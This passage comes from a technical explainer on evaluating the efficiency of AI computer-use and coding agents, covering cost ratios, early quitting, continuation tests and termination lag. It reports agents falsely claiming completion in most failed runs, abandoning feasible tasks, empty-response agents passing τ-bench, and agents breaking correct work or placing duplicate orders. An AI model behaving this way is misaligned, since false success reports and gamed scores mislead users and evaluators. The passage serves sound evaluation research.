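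GPT-5.5 costs less than Opus 4.7 per checkpoint but more per completed task ($196 versus $185). GPT-5.5 is cheaper to run, and the two models' partial scores are nearly equal (49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Opus 4.7). But Opus 4.7 completes 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completes 13.0%, so the checkpoints Opus 4.7 reaches more often add up to a finished task. The paper draws the same conclusion about the Claude Opus models in general. The difference in cost per completed task is too small to rely on, because one more completed task out of the 108 would have lowered GPT-5.5's figure to $184.

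MiniMax is by far the cheapest on both money measures, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that it is the best value. Its $52 is the price of about 22 attempts, of which 21 fail. Someone has to find out which one succeeded, since an agent's own announcement that it has finished proves little. If reviewing an attempt costs $R$, the cost per completed task becomes

$$\frac{\text{cost per attempt} + R}{\text{completion rate}}$$

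MiniMax is the cheapest until a review costs about $8, when Opus 4.7 becomes the cheapest. With $R$ at $20, a modest sum for checking work that takes a skilled person over an hour, MiniMax is the most expensive.

Cost per completed task is also an average over this mix of tasks, so it shouldn't be read as the price of completing one more. MiniMax completed five of the 108 tasks at $52 per completed task, but nothing suggests that spending another $52 would complete a sixth. If an agent fails a task because it can't do that kind of work, paying for more attempts raises the total cost without completing the task. The number of tasks completed therefore has to appear next to the cost figure.

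Some agents use tokens before their first task begins, to build up a memory of the software. *From Interaction to Capability* includes these tokens in an agent's cost per solved task, along with the tokens used for later reviews and repairs. Suppose building the memory takes 10 million tokens. That adds 200,000 tokens per solved task if the agent solves 50 tasks, but only 10,000 if it solves 1,000. A 50-task evaluation can therefore greatly overstate the agent's cost per task in daily use, while leaving out the preparation understates it.

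### Runs with no progress

Cost per checkpoint is undefined for a run that meets no checkpoints, because the formula divides by zero. Leaving such runs out badly understates the cost. Suppose an agent spends $2 on a task and meets four checkpoints, then spends $6 on another and meets none. Counting only the first run gives $0.50 per checkpoint, while dividing total cost by total checkpoints gives the true figure of $2. Such runs are common, since MiniMax scored zero on 45% of its OSWorld 2.0 runs.

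Progress per step is defined in these cases, but it is always zero. A run that gains nothing in 3 steps and a run that gains nothing in 100 both count as zero in the mean of ratios, so the mean doesn't reflect the 97 additional wasted steps, while the ratio of totals does.

Impossible tasks, such as the 30 in the original OSWorld, can produce very high progress per step. An agent that correctly gives up on one in its first step makes 100% progress per step, compared with 2% for a perfect 50-step run. A few such tasks would dominate a mean of these ratios, so an evaluator should calculate progress per step only for feasible tasks and report the impossible ones separately.

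### Unequal checkpoints

Any ratio based on checkpoints rewards agents for completing the easy ones. In the invented receipts task, Agent X does the four one-minute jobs and Agent Y matches the 40 receipts. If X needs 8 steps and Y needs 40, then with equal weights X makes 10% progress per step and Y makes 0.5%. Weighting the checkpoints by how long they take a person gives X 1.25% and Y 2.25%.

The choice of weights matters more when cost is divided by progress than it does for the score alone, because easy checkpoints tend to be both plentiful and cheap. One check is to calculate the cost only for tasks on which both agents met the same checkpoints, which removes the difference in what they achieved but leaves fewer tasks to compare. Costs per checkpoint can't be compared across benchmarks, because their checkpoints weren't designed to represent equal amounts of work.

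### Changing prices

A change in one token price can change which agent is cheaper, even if both behave as before. Suppose agent H reads 1,000,000 tokens per completed task and writes 20,000, while agent J reads 400,000 and writes 100,000. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, H costs $2.20 per task and J costs $1.80. If the provider cuts the price of reading to $0.50 per million, H costs $0.70 and J costs $1.20.

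Adding up tokens without prices doesn't solve this, because it treats tokens read and tokens written as equally expensive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent metrics, describes a score that also converts each tool call into a fixed number of tokens, then divides the total by the number of completed tasks. The result then depends a good deal on the choice of conversion rate. It is simpler to report each kind of token separately, per completed task.

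### Choosing a ratio

The ratio a report puts first should depend on what happens to unfinished work. If the user throws it away, as with a form that the agent filled in but never submitted, only completed tasks have value, so the right measure is cost per completed task, including the cost of review. If a person will pick up where the agent stopped, cost per checkpoint is more useful. On OSWorld 2.0, cost per checkpoint would favor GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.7, provided that the checkpoints GPT-5.5 misses aren't the ones that take a person longest.

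Progress per step works best for comparing versions of one agent on the same tasks, because the harness and the meaning of a step stay the same. A drop in the ratio then points to wasted steps, which a developer can find in the trajectories. The ratio works less well for choosing between products, because the price of a step may differ a hundredfold between them.

Showing that an agent is inefficient in absolute terms requires a reference trajectory. The evaluator should then report path efficiency on completed tasks separately from the success rate. Combining them in SPL or WES is convenient for a leaderboard, but an SPL of 0.5 could come from an agent that always succeeds by roundabout routes or from one that fails half the time, and these problems need very different fixes.

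## Tell early quitting from efficiency

Progress per step can reward an agent for stopping as soon as the easy work is done. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints of equal weight. Agent A meets the three easiest in 6 steps and declares the task finished. Agent B also meets those three in 6 steps, but keeps going and meets all ten by step 40.

| Agent | Steps | Checkpoints met | Progress per step |
|---|---|---|---|
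| A | 6 | 3 of 10 | 30% ÷ 6 = 5% |
| B | 40 | 10 of 10 | 100% ÷ 40 = 2.5% |

A's ratio is twice as high, although both agents worked at the same speed until A stopped. B's is lower only because it went on to the harder part of the task, where seven checkpoints took 34 steps, or about 2.1% per step.

### When stopping raises the ratio

Let $P$ be an agent's progress after $n$ steps, and let $\Delta$ be what the next step is expected to add. Taking that step raises the ratio only if

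$$\frac{P+\Delta}{n+1} > \frac{P}{n}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \Delta > \frac{P}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is the agent's average so far. Stopping gives a higher ratio than taking one more step whenever that step is expected to add less than this average. Many necessary steps, such as opening a menu, add nothing by themselves, so it is more realistic to consider a stretch of $k$ steps that together add $G$. The stretch raises the ratio only if $G/k > P/n$. After step 6, the average is 5% per step and the remaining work would add 2.1% per step, so an agent that maximizes progress per step quits.

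A fast start makes quitting more attractive. If B had needed 30 steps for the first three checkpoints, its average would have been 1% per step, and finishing the task at 2.1% per step would have raised it.

If the finished task is worth $V$ to the user, each step costs $c$, and value grows in proportion to progress, more work is worthwhile as long as $G/k > c/V$, whatever the agent's past average. For a $20 task with steps at 10 cents, the threshold is 0.5% progress per step. Progress over the remaining seven checkpoints would be well above that, so A's stop is premature abandonment, meaning that further work would still have gained checkpoints worth their cost.

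The ratio is a good guide if similar tasks are in endless supply, the number of steps is fixed, and every checkpoint is equally valuable. With 240 steps, A would collect 120 checkpoints from 40 tasks and B would collect 60 from six. But A would finish none of its tasks, while B would finish all six.

### What quitting does to each measure

Suppose both agents attempt 100 tasks, each with ten checkpoints. Both complete the 40 easy tasks in 10 steps each. A quits each of the 60 hard tasks after 6 steps, with three checkpoints met. B completes 20 of the hard tasks in 40 steps each and reaches the 100-step limit on each of the other 40, with five checkpoints met.

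| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 40% | 60% |
| Mean partial score | 58% | 80% |
| Mean steps per task | 7.6 | 52 |
| Progress per step (mean of ratios) | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Steps per completed task | 19 | 87 |

A looks better on all three efficiency measures. Its mean step count is low because quitting turns long runs into short ones, and its progress per step is high because it quits before the hard checkpoints, which would have lowered the average. It also takes fewer steps per completed task, even counting the steps in failed runs, because B took 4,000 of its 5,200 steps on tasks it never finished.

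Quitting doesn't always improve steps per completed task. If A also gave up on half of the easy tasks after 6 steps, its figure would rise from 19 to 34. The measure improves only when the agent abandons tasks that would have taken many steps to complete.

B's extra work is easier to judge separately. B took 4,440 more steps than A and completed 20 more tasks, or 222 steps per extra task. At 5 cents a step, each extra task cost about $11, which a user can compare with the cost of having a person do it.

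Real rankings can reverse in the same way. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. These agents write code instead of clicking through software, but they save their work as they go, and the benchmark can score nearly every saved version, so their progress can be tracked throughout the run. The table shows four of the seven models. Both gain columns give points gained after the first 5% of the budget, one per full budget of time allotted and the other per full budget of time actually worked.

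| Model | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allotted | Gain per time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1st) | 64.7 (5th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4th) | 78.6 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6th) | 122.8 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7th) | 118.6 (2nd) |

The two models that stopped earliest rank last on one measure and first on the other. To see whether they had stopped too soon, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, they gained 7.2 points. Many of the agents that stopped early could probably have scored higher too.

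### How Odysseys' failed runs ended

Jang and colleagues examined the Odysseys runs that scored zero and found that the two leading models tended to fail in opposite ways. GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven tasks. On four of these, it wrote a long plan that correctly identified which pages to visit and what to collect, then ended the run with an empty action after a few steps, sometimes without touching the browser. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on twelve tasks. On six of these, it kept researching until the budget ran out and never produced the document the user wanted. Claude hit the 100-step cap on 39% of all tasks.

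GPT-5.4's four empty endings are clear cases of quitting, but they explain little of its apparent efficiency. If all four runs had lasted the full 100 steps, its average over the 200 tasks would have risen by at most two steps, while Opus averaged 17 more steps than GPT-5.4. The four runs didn't raise GPT-5.4's progress per step either, since runs without progress count as zero. An agent can gain on that measure by quitting only if it has already met some checkpoints, as agent A does.

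An empty action is also ambiguous, because the model may have decided to stop or may have failed to write its next click in a format the harness can parse. Prompting the model once more before ending the run would catch many of these formatting errors.

Many of Opus's capped runs were unfinished rather than hopeless, since doubling the limit let it complete far more of the tasks.

### Most failed runs end with a claim of success

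Computer-use agents rarely announce that they are giving up. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports how failed runs ended on 361 OSWorld tasks with a 100-step limit. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, 105 runs, or 95.5% of failures, ended in a false claim of completion. With Gemini 3 Flash, 102 runs did, or 91.9% of failures. Similarly, agents claimed the work was complete in 86.7% of the AutoLab runs that they ended themselves.

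The team tried to prevent false claims of completion by adding a check. At the start of a task, the agent turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen at the end. When the agent wants to stop, a separate model call compares the screen and the recent steps with the original instruction and can reject the claim that the task is done. In one run, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. It declared itself done after editing one master slide, but the check rejected the claim because the number was still gray and the file unsaved. The agent then found a second master slide, changed the color there and declared itself done again. The check rejected this claim too because the file was still unsaved.

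The check made only a modest difference. False claims fell from 105 to 91 with Sonnet and from 102 to 100 with Gemini. Sonnet's success rate was 2.9 points higher with the check. Gemini's was 1.4 points higher with a 100-step limit but 2.9 points lower with a 50-step limit, perhaps because the verification used up steps that the agent needed for the task.

An agent may drift from the goal, keep working for dozens of steps, and then falsely claim success, so a false claim of success isn't always an early stop. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, the small model gpt-oss-20b improved more when a stronger model checked its work at milestones than when a detector looked for signs that it was stuck. This is consistent with an agent confidently doing the wrong thing.

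Progress and unused budget help to distinguish early quitting from efficiency. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several workload sizes, flags a failed final answer if the agent had made less than 25% progress and had more than half of its budget left. This applies to about 2% of failed answers at the 64K workload size and roughly half at the 1M size. Early quitting may therefore barely appear in a pilot study with short tasks but account for many of the failures on long ones.

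### Five endings to record separately

A log that says only "agent stopped" combines endings that call for different responses.

| Ending | State of the work | What the agent reports | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completion | every checkpoint met | finished | success |
| False claim of completion | at least one checkpoint missing | finished | failure, with its partial score |
| Giving up on a feasible task | at least one checkpoint missing | impossible, or nothing at all | failure, with its partial score |
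| Correct report of an infeasible task | the request can't be met, and nothing is damaged | impossible, for the right reason | success, in a separate total |
| Stopping to ask the user | the next step depends on the user's answer | a question | a pause, until the user replies |

Runs that end because of the step limit or a crash need their own labels, since the agent didn't choose to stop.

The evaluator has to record the state of the work independently of the agent's report. For example, *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents in simulated physical environments, where an agent can end a run only by submitting a report with a status and a justification. The benchmark compares the status with the true state of the environment. If the budget runs out before the agent reports, the run counts as a failure to report, whatever the agent has achieved.

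Quitting can result from a mistaken belief that a task is impossible. When seven college students attempted tasks from *VisualWebArena* (2024), some searched for a particular post for 5 to 10 minutes, failed to find it and concluded that the task was unachievable. An agent that makes the same mistake needs a better search strategy, while one that falsely reports success needs to check its work more carefully.

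Stopping to ask is sometimes the best thing an agent can do. If the address book in the expenses task contains two people called Dana, guessing could send the company's expenses to a stranger. But in an evaluation with nobody to answer, the question ends the run, and the agent appears to have given up. The evaluator can solve this by adding a scripted user who can supply a few facts. The evaluator should also check that the agent did ask a question. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes a review of 100 attempts that ended after a single turn. In 99 of them, the agent had made no substantive request to the user.

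### Tasks that reward giving up

Benchmarks include infeasible tasks to catch agents that invent an answer or force a result. Early web benchmarks also told agents they could give up. *WebArena* (2023) instructed the agent to stop if it believed the task was impossible, and called this instruction the "unachievable hint". Human annotators received largely the same guidelines, so the comparison with people was fair. But an agent that always gives up responds correctly to every impossible task without examining any of them.

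The problem was much larger on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. If the customer asks for a ticket change that the airline's rules forbid, the correct database is the one the agent started with, so an agent that does nothing matches it.

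In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a slightly lower retail result of 5 out of 115 tasks. Zhu and colleagues also found that the model judging WebArena's impossible tasks accepted an empty reply as correct.

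The GPT-4o comparison is old, but the design problem remains relevant. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still contains many tasks in which the agent should refuse. But newer benchmarks can avoid passing agents that do nothing useful. On *MultiVerse*, an agent that gives one uninformative reply and does nothing else passes none of the 397 validation tasks.

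On the original OSWorld, an agent that issues FAIL as its first action on all 369 tasks gets the 30 impossible ones right. Its completion rate is only 8.1%, but its mean progress per step is also 8.1%, because each of those 30 runs earns full credit in one step. An agent that got every task right in 13 steps would score lower on progress per step, at 7.7%.

If feasible and infeasible tasks are scored separately, this agent gets 0% and 100% respectively, but averaging the two scores would hide the difference by giving it 50%. The evaluator can also pair each impossible task with a nearly identical feasible one, such as a ticket that the rules do allow the agent to change, so that an agent has to investigate to get both right.

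### When ending a run early saves money

Some runs are hopeless, and it makes sense to end them. *Termination Lag* (2026), a study of coding agents that stop too late, notes that most methods for stopping early predict either failure or success from the record of the run.

In *AGENTSTOP*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failure for agents that run on a laptop, where wasted work drains the battery. Their small classifier uses the model's confidence in the words it wrote, the amount it wrote, and how much each step repeated the one before. The classifier runs once, after a fixed step, and either stops the agent or lets it continue. On difficult question-answering and coding tasks, it cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% and stopped fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

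The team counts the energy already spent on a run as waste if the classifier mistakenly ends a run that would have succeeded. Stopping runs too readily can therefore increase waste, and in some of their settings it did. With a much smaller model, the predictions were no better than guessing.

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents summaries of similar bugs that earlier runs had fixed. Guided by these summaries, an agent can stop when its fix looks good enough, and some agents can also stop when the bug looks too hard for them. Across six combinations of agent and model, cost fell by 19% to 55%, with an average of 32%. The share of bugs fixed never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and rose in four of the six. Part of the saving comes from recognizing success sooner, so the 32% doesn't measure the saving from abandoning hopeless cases alone.

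The money saved per success lost shows how good a stopping rule is. With Trae Agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, EET saved about $62 over 500 bugs and fixed one fewer bug. When Guo and colleagues removed past experience from EET but kept the early stopping, Trae Agent on GPT-5-mini saved about $95 but fixed 52 fewer bugs, or $1.83 saved for each fix lost. A simple limit on the number of turns caused a similar drop, lowering the share of bugs fixed by 10.7 percentage points on average while cutting costs by 41%.

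Predicting which attempts will fail is harder than these savings suggest. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested whether the early part of a coding run predicts its outcome. Among attempts at the same task, the average probability that a predictor ranked a successful run above a failed one was 0.50, the same as chance. Nearly all of the apparent benefit over restarting runs at random came from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. A stopping rule based on such predictions therefore mostly stops runs on hard tasks, which may be the ones the user most wants to hand over.

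A long stretch without improvement is weak evidence too. Zheng and colleagues found that it lowers the chance of an improvement soon but doesn't predict how large the next one will be. Headroom, the gap between a run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the same task, did predict the size. Even after an AutoLab agent had gone 30% of its budget without improving, letting it continue produced a score 6.2 points higher than giving the same time to a fresh run.

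Computer-use evaluators can apply the same idea after a run ends. If other agents met the checkpoints that a stopped run is missing, more progress was possible on the task. Stopping was more likely to be sensible if no agent has ever met them.

### How to detect early quitting

**The log should record why each run ended.** The reason should be one of the five endings or an outside cause, listed with the agent's last message and the steps left in the budget. FrontierSWE doesn't record the reason, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer it. Almost all early endings came shortly after a submission, which suggested that the agents had chosen to stop. Sorting the log by low progress and high unused budget, as *SkillHorizon* does, identifies suspicious runs to read.

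**Comparing progress at equal steps helps tell early quitting from efficiency.** Agents A and B both have three checkpoints at step 6, so A isn't faster. By step 40, B has ten and A still has three. A stopped run has to stay in the average at its final level, because the runs that lasted longer may be an unusual group. Comparing agents early, while most are still working, also helps. Zheng and colleagues did this between 5% and 20% of the AutoLab budget, and the two early stoppers still ranked first and third. Those models did work quickly, but they also stopped with points left to gain.

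The most direct check is a continuation test, which restarts a sample of stopped runs to show what the agent could still have done. When an agent stops, the harness saves the virtual machine and the run's history. The evaluator then picks stopped runs at random, restores them and sends each agent the same message, such as "Check the original request and continue until every part is done. If nothing is left to do, stop." The message must not name the missing checkpoint, since that would give the agent information it didn't have. Each resumed run gets the same number of extra steps, and the verifier scores the state before and after them.

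The sample should include some correct completions, because an agent told to "continue" may change work that was already right. The following result is invented.

| Original ending | Runs resumed | Checkpoints gained | Checkpoints lost | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of completion | 40 | 96 | 4 | 800 |
| Giving up on a feasible task | 10 | 6 | 0 | 200 |
| Correct completion | 20 | 0 | 6 | 100 |

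A lot of achievable work remained after the false claims. The agent gained a net 92 checkpoints in 800 steps, or about 9 steps each. At 5 cents a step, that is 43 cents per checkpoint. If a checkpoint saves a person even a few minutes, most of these stops were premature. After giving up, the agent needed 33 steps per checkpoint, or $1.67, so those stops are easier to defend. The last row gives a reason not to send the message after every run, since it damaged work that was already complete.

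There is little published evidence from tests of this kind. Zheng and colleagues cite the Infrathon study, in which the harness kept agents running after they declared completion. Scores rose by 7% to 25%, but in only three selected runs. Zheng and colleagues' own analysis replayed recorded runs, so it could test fresh restarts but not continuation. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, within the original time budget, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. This worked only because the benchmark kept the best result. When the last attempt was kept instead, the score was about 8 points lower than for a single run.

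A continuation test is for diagnosis, so the original score should remain the agent's result. In real use, the user usually doesn't know that work is missing and won't be there to tell the agent to continue.

An evaluation should include a baseline that quits at once, and report each agent's score next to this score for doing no work. One version of the baseline should declare success, one should declare the task impossible, and one should say nothing, because a verifier may reward them differently.

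The evaluator can make a more demanding baseline from existing trajectories by cutting each one off right after its first gain in progress and recalculating the measures. If the shortened runs have higher progress per step than the full ones, progress per step favors early quitting on these tasks and can't fairly rank agents that stop at different points.

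## Tell useful checking from work after the task is done

An agent can also waste steps by continuing after the task is done, but not every late step is wasted. In the six-step run of the expenses task, the agent met its last checkpoint at step 5 and then opened the Sent folder to look at the message. This check added no progress and lowered progress per step from 20% to 16.7%, but it would have given the agent a chance to notice a missing attachment.

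Reading has the same problem. In one recorded run of the expense-claim task in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent scrolled through a policy document at step 9 to find the account codes for airfare and living costs. At step 139 it opened an old report to find the employee number. Neither step filled in a field, but the agent needed both to complete the form correctly. A check earns no credit even when it prompts a repair that earns credit by meeting a checkpoint.

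*LAMB* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, has a better test for wasted actions. An action is redundant only if it doesn't reveal anything new, change anything relevant to the task or prepare for a later step. The evaluator judges this from what was known before the action, so searching the wrong folder isn't redundant merely because the file was elsewhere. Repeating a command isn't always redundant either, since a retry may succeed once the agent has fixed what blocked it.

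### How long coding agents carry on after a correct fix

The most detailed measurements come from *Termination Lag* (November 2026), which studied coding agents rather than computer-use agents. It ran five models on three editions of SWE-bench: Verified (500 Python tasks), Multilingual (300 tasks in nine languages) and the harder Pro. After every step, a program between the agent and the model saved the current patch, meaning all the agent's code changes so far. When the run ended, the team ran the benchmark's official tests on each distinct patch. The agents never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't influence them.

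If $F$ is the first step after which the patch passes the tests and $S$ is the step at which the agent stops, then

$$\text{termination lag} = S - F, \qquad \text{normalized lag} = \frac{S-F}{S}.$$

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it corrected one line. It never edited the source code again but kept testing until step 45, and the final patch solved the task. The lag between the fix and the end of the run is 45 − 23 = 22 steps, or 49% of the run.

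The table shows the study's four core settings. The step counts, lags and context growth are medians over solved runs, so the lag isn't exactly the difference between the two rows above it.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First correct patch | step 30 | step 34 | step 38 | step 50 |
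| Agent stops | step 48 | step 54 | step 95 | step 108 |
| Termination lag | 16 steps | 18 steps | 57 steps | 56 steps |
| Normalized lag | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Growth of the context during the lag | 30% | 28% | 78% | 55% |
| Later steps spent verifying | 63% | 62% | 59% | 48% |
| Correct patch broken, then repaired | 3% | 10% | 11% | 31% |
| Correct patch broken for good | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

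The last two rows are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point. Newer commercial models also kept working after reaching a correct patch, with a median lag on Verified of 10 steps (54% of the run) for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6 steps (36%) for GPT-6 Luna. Changing the agent software made little difference to Qwen3-Coder's normalized lag, which was 37% with the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

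In the settings where the study classified the later steps, 48% to 63% of those steps were verification and another 15% to 29% were spent exploring the code. Only 2% to 6% were further edits to the source, except for Seed-OSS on Pro, where the share was 19%. These edits can break a correct patch, and 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. For Laguna on Multilingual, stopping every run at its first correct patch would have raised the share of tasks solved from 48% to about 52%.

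The lag probably makes up a larger share of the cost than of the steps, because the history the model rereads grows with each call. But the study ran each task only once and measured steps rather than money.

### Why the agent can't simply stop there

Stopping at the first correct patch would cut a median of 35% to 60% of the steps from solved runs in the core settings. This is an upper limit on the saving, because identifying the first correct patch requires the hidden tests. Without them, the agent needs some of the later steps to gather its own evidence that the patch is correct.

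The measure also starts counting only after checking can no longer improve the score. Checking can help only before then, in runs where the first attempt was wrong. Among runs that reached a correct patch, the first patch was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the setting. The other runs would have failed if the agent had stopped after its first edit.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this earlier stage for ten agents that work through a command line. They located the first complete solution in each run, replayed the run up to that point on a fresh machine and scored the result with the official tests. On average, 31.9% of these first solutions were correct, compared with 57.3% at the end of the run. The change has two parts:

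$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{initial accuracy} + \text{wrong}\rightarrow\text{right} - \text{right}\rightarrow\text{wrong}$$

The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. When their checks found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time, so an agent may have good reason to check again. But the 25-point gain probably overstates the benefit of checking, because an agent that expects to test its work can start with a rough version.

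A more direct test is to change how much an agent checks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told four coding models to write more or fewer new test files than usual. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The number of model calls or tokens changed substantially for three of the models. This is good evidence that much test writing is unnecessary, but the agents could still run existing tests and inspect their code in other ways, so it doesn't show that they can do without checking.

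A step count can also miss checking. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent proposed five candidate actions at every step and a separate verifier scored them. The average run fell from 46.4 steps to 35.9, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 75.5% to 76.0%. Progress per step therefore rose by about 30%, but the total cost was 2.32 times as high.

### Desktop agents seem to check too little

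*OSWorld 2.0* suggests that computer use has the opposite problem. It divides runs into five-step stretches and sorts them by activity. Working out what is on the screen takes 15.5% of the effort, reasoning about how the tools work 13.8%, extracting information 12.8% and verification 9.8%. Recovery and repair together take less than 7% for every model analyzed.

The coding agents spent roughly 22% to 35% of a solved run verifying after the first correct patch, estimated by multiplying the normalized lag by the share of later steps spent verifying. This excludes checks made before that patch. The two studies define their categories differently, and *OSWorld 2.0* includes failed runs, so the size of the gap between coding and desktop agents is uncertain. It is plausible that coding agents verify more, because they can test a whole program with one command, while a desktop agent may have to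 reopen and read several windows.

The low share of repair matters because the agents failed most of these tasks, often with errors that a final check could have caught. In the expense-claim task, the submitted claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Agents sometimes noticed a problem but didn't change their plan.

More checking helps only if it examines the right thing. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, reports that agents often confirm that a file exists or a command ran without looking at the contents. In the expenses task, such a check would find march.pdf but miss a wrong total. Agents can also keep retrying or rechecking without learning enough to move on. *OSWorld 2.0* labels such runs as churn, and it gave that label to 61 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 103 of MiniMax M3's.

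Small models may be unable to use the result of a check. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave one such model written feedback whenever a verifier rejected its claim to be done, but it repeated the claim in 73.4% of cases. They then tried a simpler rule, which samples four more possible actions when the agent wants to stop and accepts the stop only if all of them agree. With this rule alone, OpenCUA-7B's success rate on OSWorld rose from 27.2% to 31.1% under a 50-step limit, averaged over five trials. Checking before stopping also helped another agent, CoAct-1, whose success rate rose by 3.8 points on a subset of OSWorld when Han and colleagues added their completion check.

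### Computer-use agents that finish and carry on

In their WebArena-Lite audit, Gan and colleagues looked for web agents that complete a task and then lose the result. They define overrun as the number of actions after the first verified completion, excluding the one action needed to answer or stop. One of their 16 failure types, "completion before stopping", covers agents that reach the required state and then keep acting, damage that state or fail to end the run properly.

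Continuing to work after the task was done was rarely the main cause of failure. The audit assigned a primary cause to each of 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs, and this was the cause of at most one. Endless scrolling up and down accounted for 32. In the 40 failures where the agent used up its budget and the reviewers could trace its progress, it never met every checkpoint. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent claimed 100% progress in its notes.

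An agent can fail to stop even when it has the answer. In one run, the task was to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, and reported full progress by step 4. It then wrote its final action in an invalid format several times, and the evaluator recorded an error.

The audit traced failed runs, so its results can't show how long successful web agents carry on. In those runs, most of the progress the agents reported came early, averaging 23.6 points at the first step, 19.0 at the second and only 4.2 by the sixth. Gan and colleagues recommend treating a plateau after a fast start as a signal to verify the work or change strategy. That is sensible because a plateau can mean the agent is either finished or stuck.

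Continuing after the task is done can cause damage when an action has consequences outside the computer. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tested an agent on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, where it had to order a logo and stop. It passed four of six runs. It typically failed by placing the correct order, misreading the screen and concluding that it hadn't ordered yet, and then placing another. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that added a new sheet in Excel as asked and then kept adding more.

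Six runs and one example are too few to show how common this is, but they do show a weakness in many checkpoints. "The account contains an order for the logo" is still true after the second order. The checkpoint should require exactly one order, just as the expenses task should require exactly one message to Dana.

Published rates of lost work also depend on the denominator. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two coding agents edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch in 60% to 69% of their failed runs. In the largest group of these runs, the agent had reached correct code and then overwrote it or kept reworking it. The 1% to 8% in *Termination Lag* is a share of runs whose patch had passed every test, a much stricter starting point.

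### How to separate useful checks from waste

1. **Find the completion step.** The harness saves a copy of the machine after each step, and the verifier scores the copies after the run. The agent must not see the scores. Replaying the recorded actions on a fresh machine takes less storage, and it worked for 98% of the runs that Luo and colleagues replayed. With mouse clicks, the evaluator also has to confirm that the replayed screens match the originals, since a window may open in a different place.

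2. **Mark the first complete attempt as well.** This is the first point at which the agent has tried every part of the task, whether or not the result is correct. Failed runs may have no completion step, and a split at the completion step alone would leave out the errors that checking caught before it.

3. **Split the run and classify the later steps.** Useful categories are first checks, repeated checks, repairs, needless changes and wrap-up, such as closing files. A check counts as repeated only if the agent had already seen the same evidence and nothing relevant had changed since.

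4. **Count the rescues and the damage.** A rescue is a task that was wrong at the first complete attempt and right at the end. Damage is the reverse. The evaluator should also count correct results that the agent broke and then restored, because they cost steps without changing the score.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and finishes its first attempt at each in 20 steps. At that point, 60 of the attempts are correct. The agent then takes another 800 steps in total, split as follows.

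| Later steps | Number | Wrong results detected | Tasks rescued | Tasks damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checks | 250 | 24 | – | – |
| Repairs | 150 | – | 15 | 0 |
| Repeated checks | 300 | 0 | – | – |
| Needless changes | 20 | – | – | 3 |
| Wrap-up | 80 | – | – | – |

The agent finishes with 60 + 15 − 3 = 72 correct tasks, a net gain of 12 from the 800 later steps. At 5 cents a step, each additional correct task cost $3.33, which is cheap if a finished task is worth $20. A ratio based on steps makes the later work look like a mistake, because the rate falls from 3.0 correct tasks per 100 steps at the first attempt to 2.6 at the end.

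Without the repeated checks and needless changes, the agent would get 75 tasks right in 2,480 steps, which would bring the rate back to 3.0 correct tasks per 100 steps. Removing all the later steps would give the same rate, but the agent would get 15 fewer tasks right.

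## Set budgets and report the comparison

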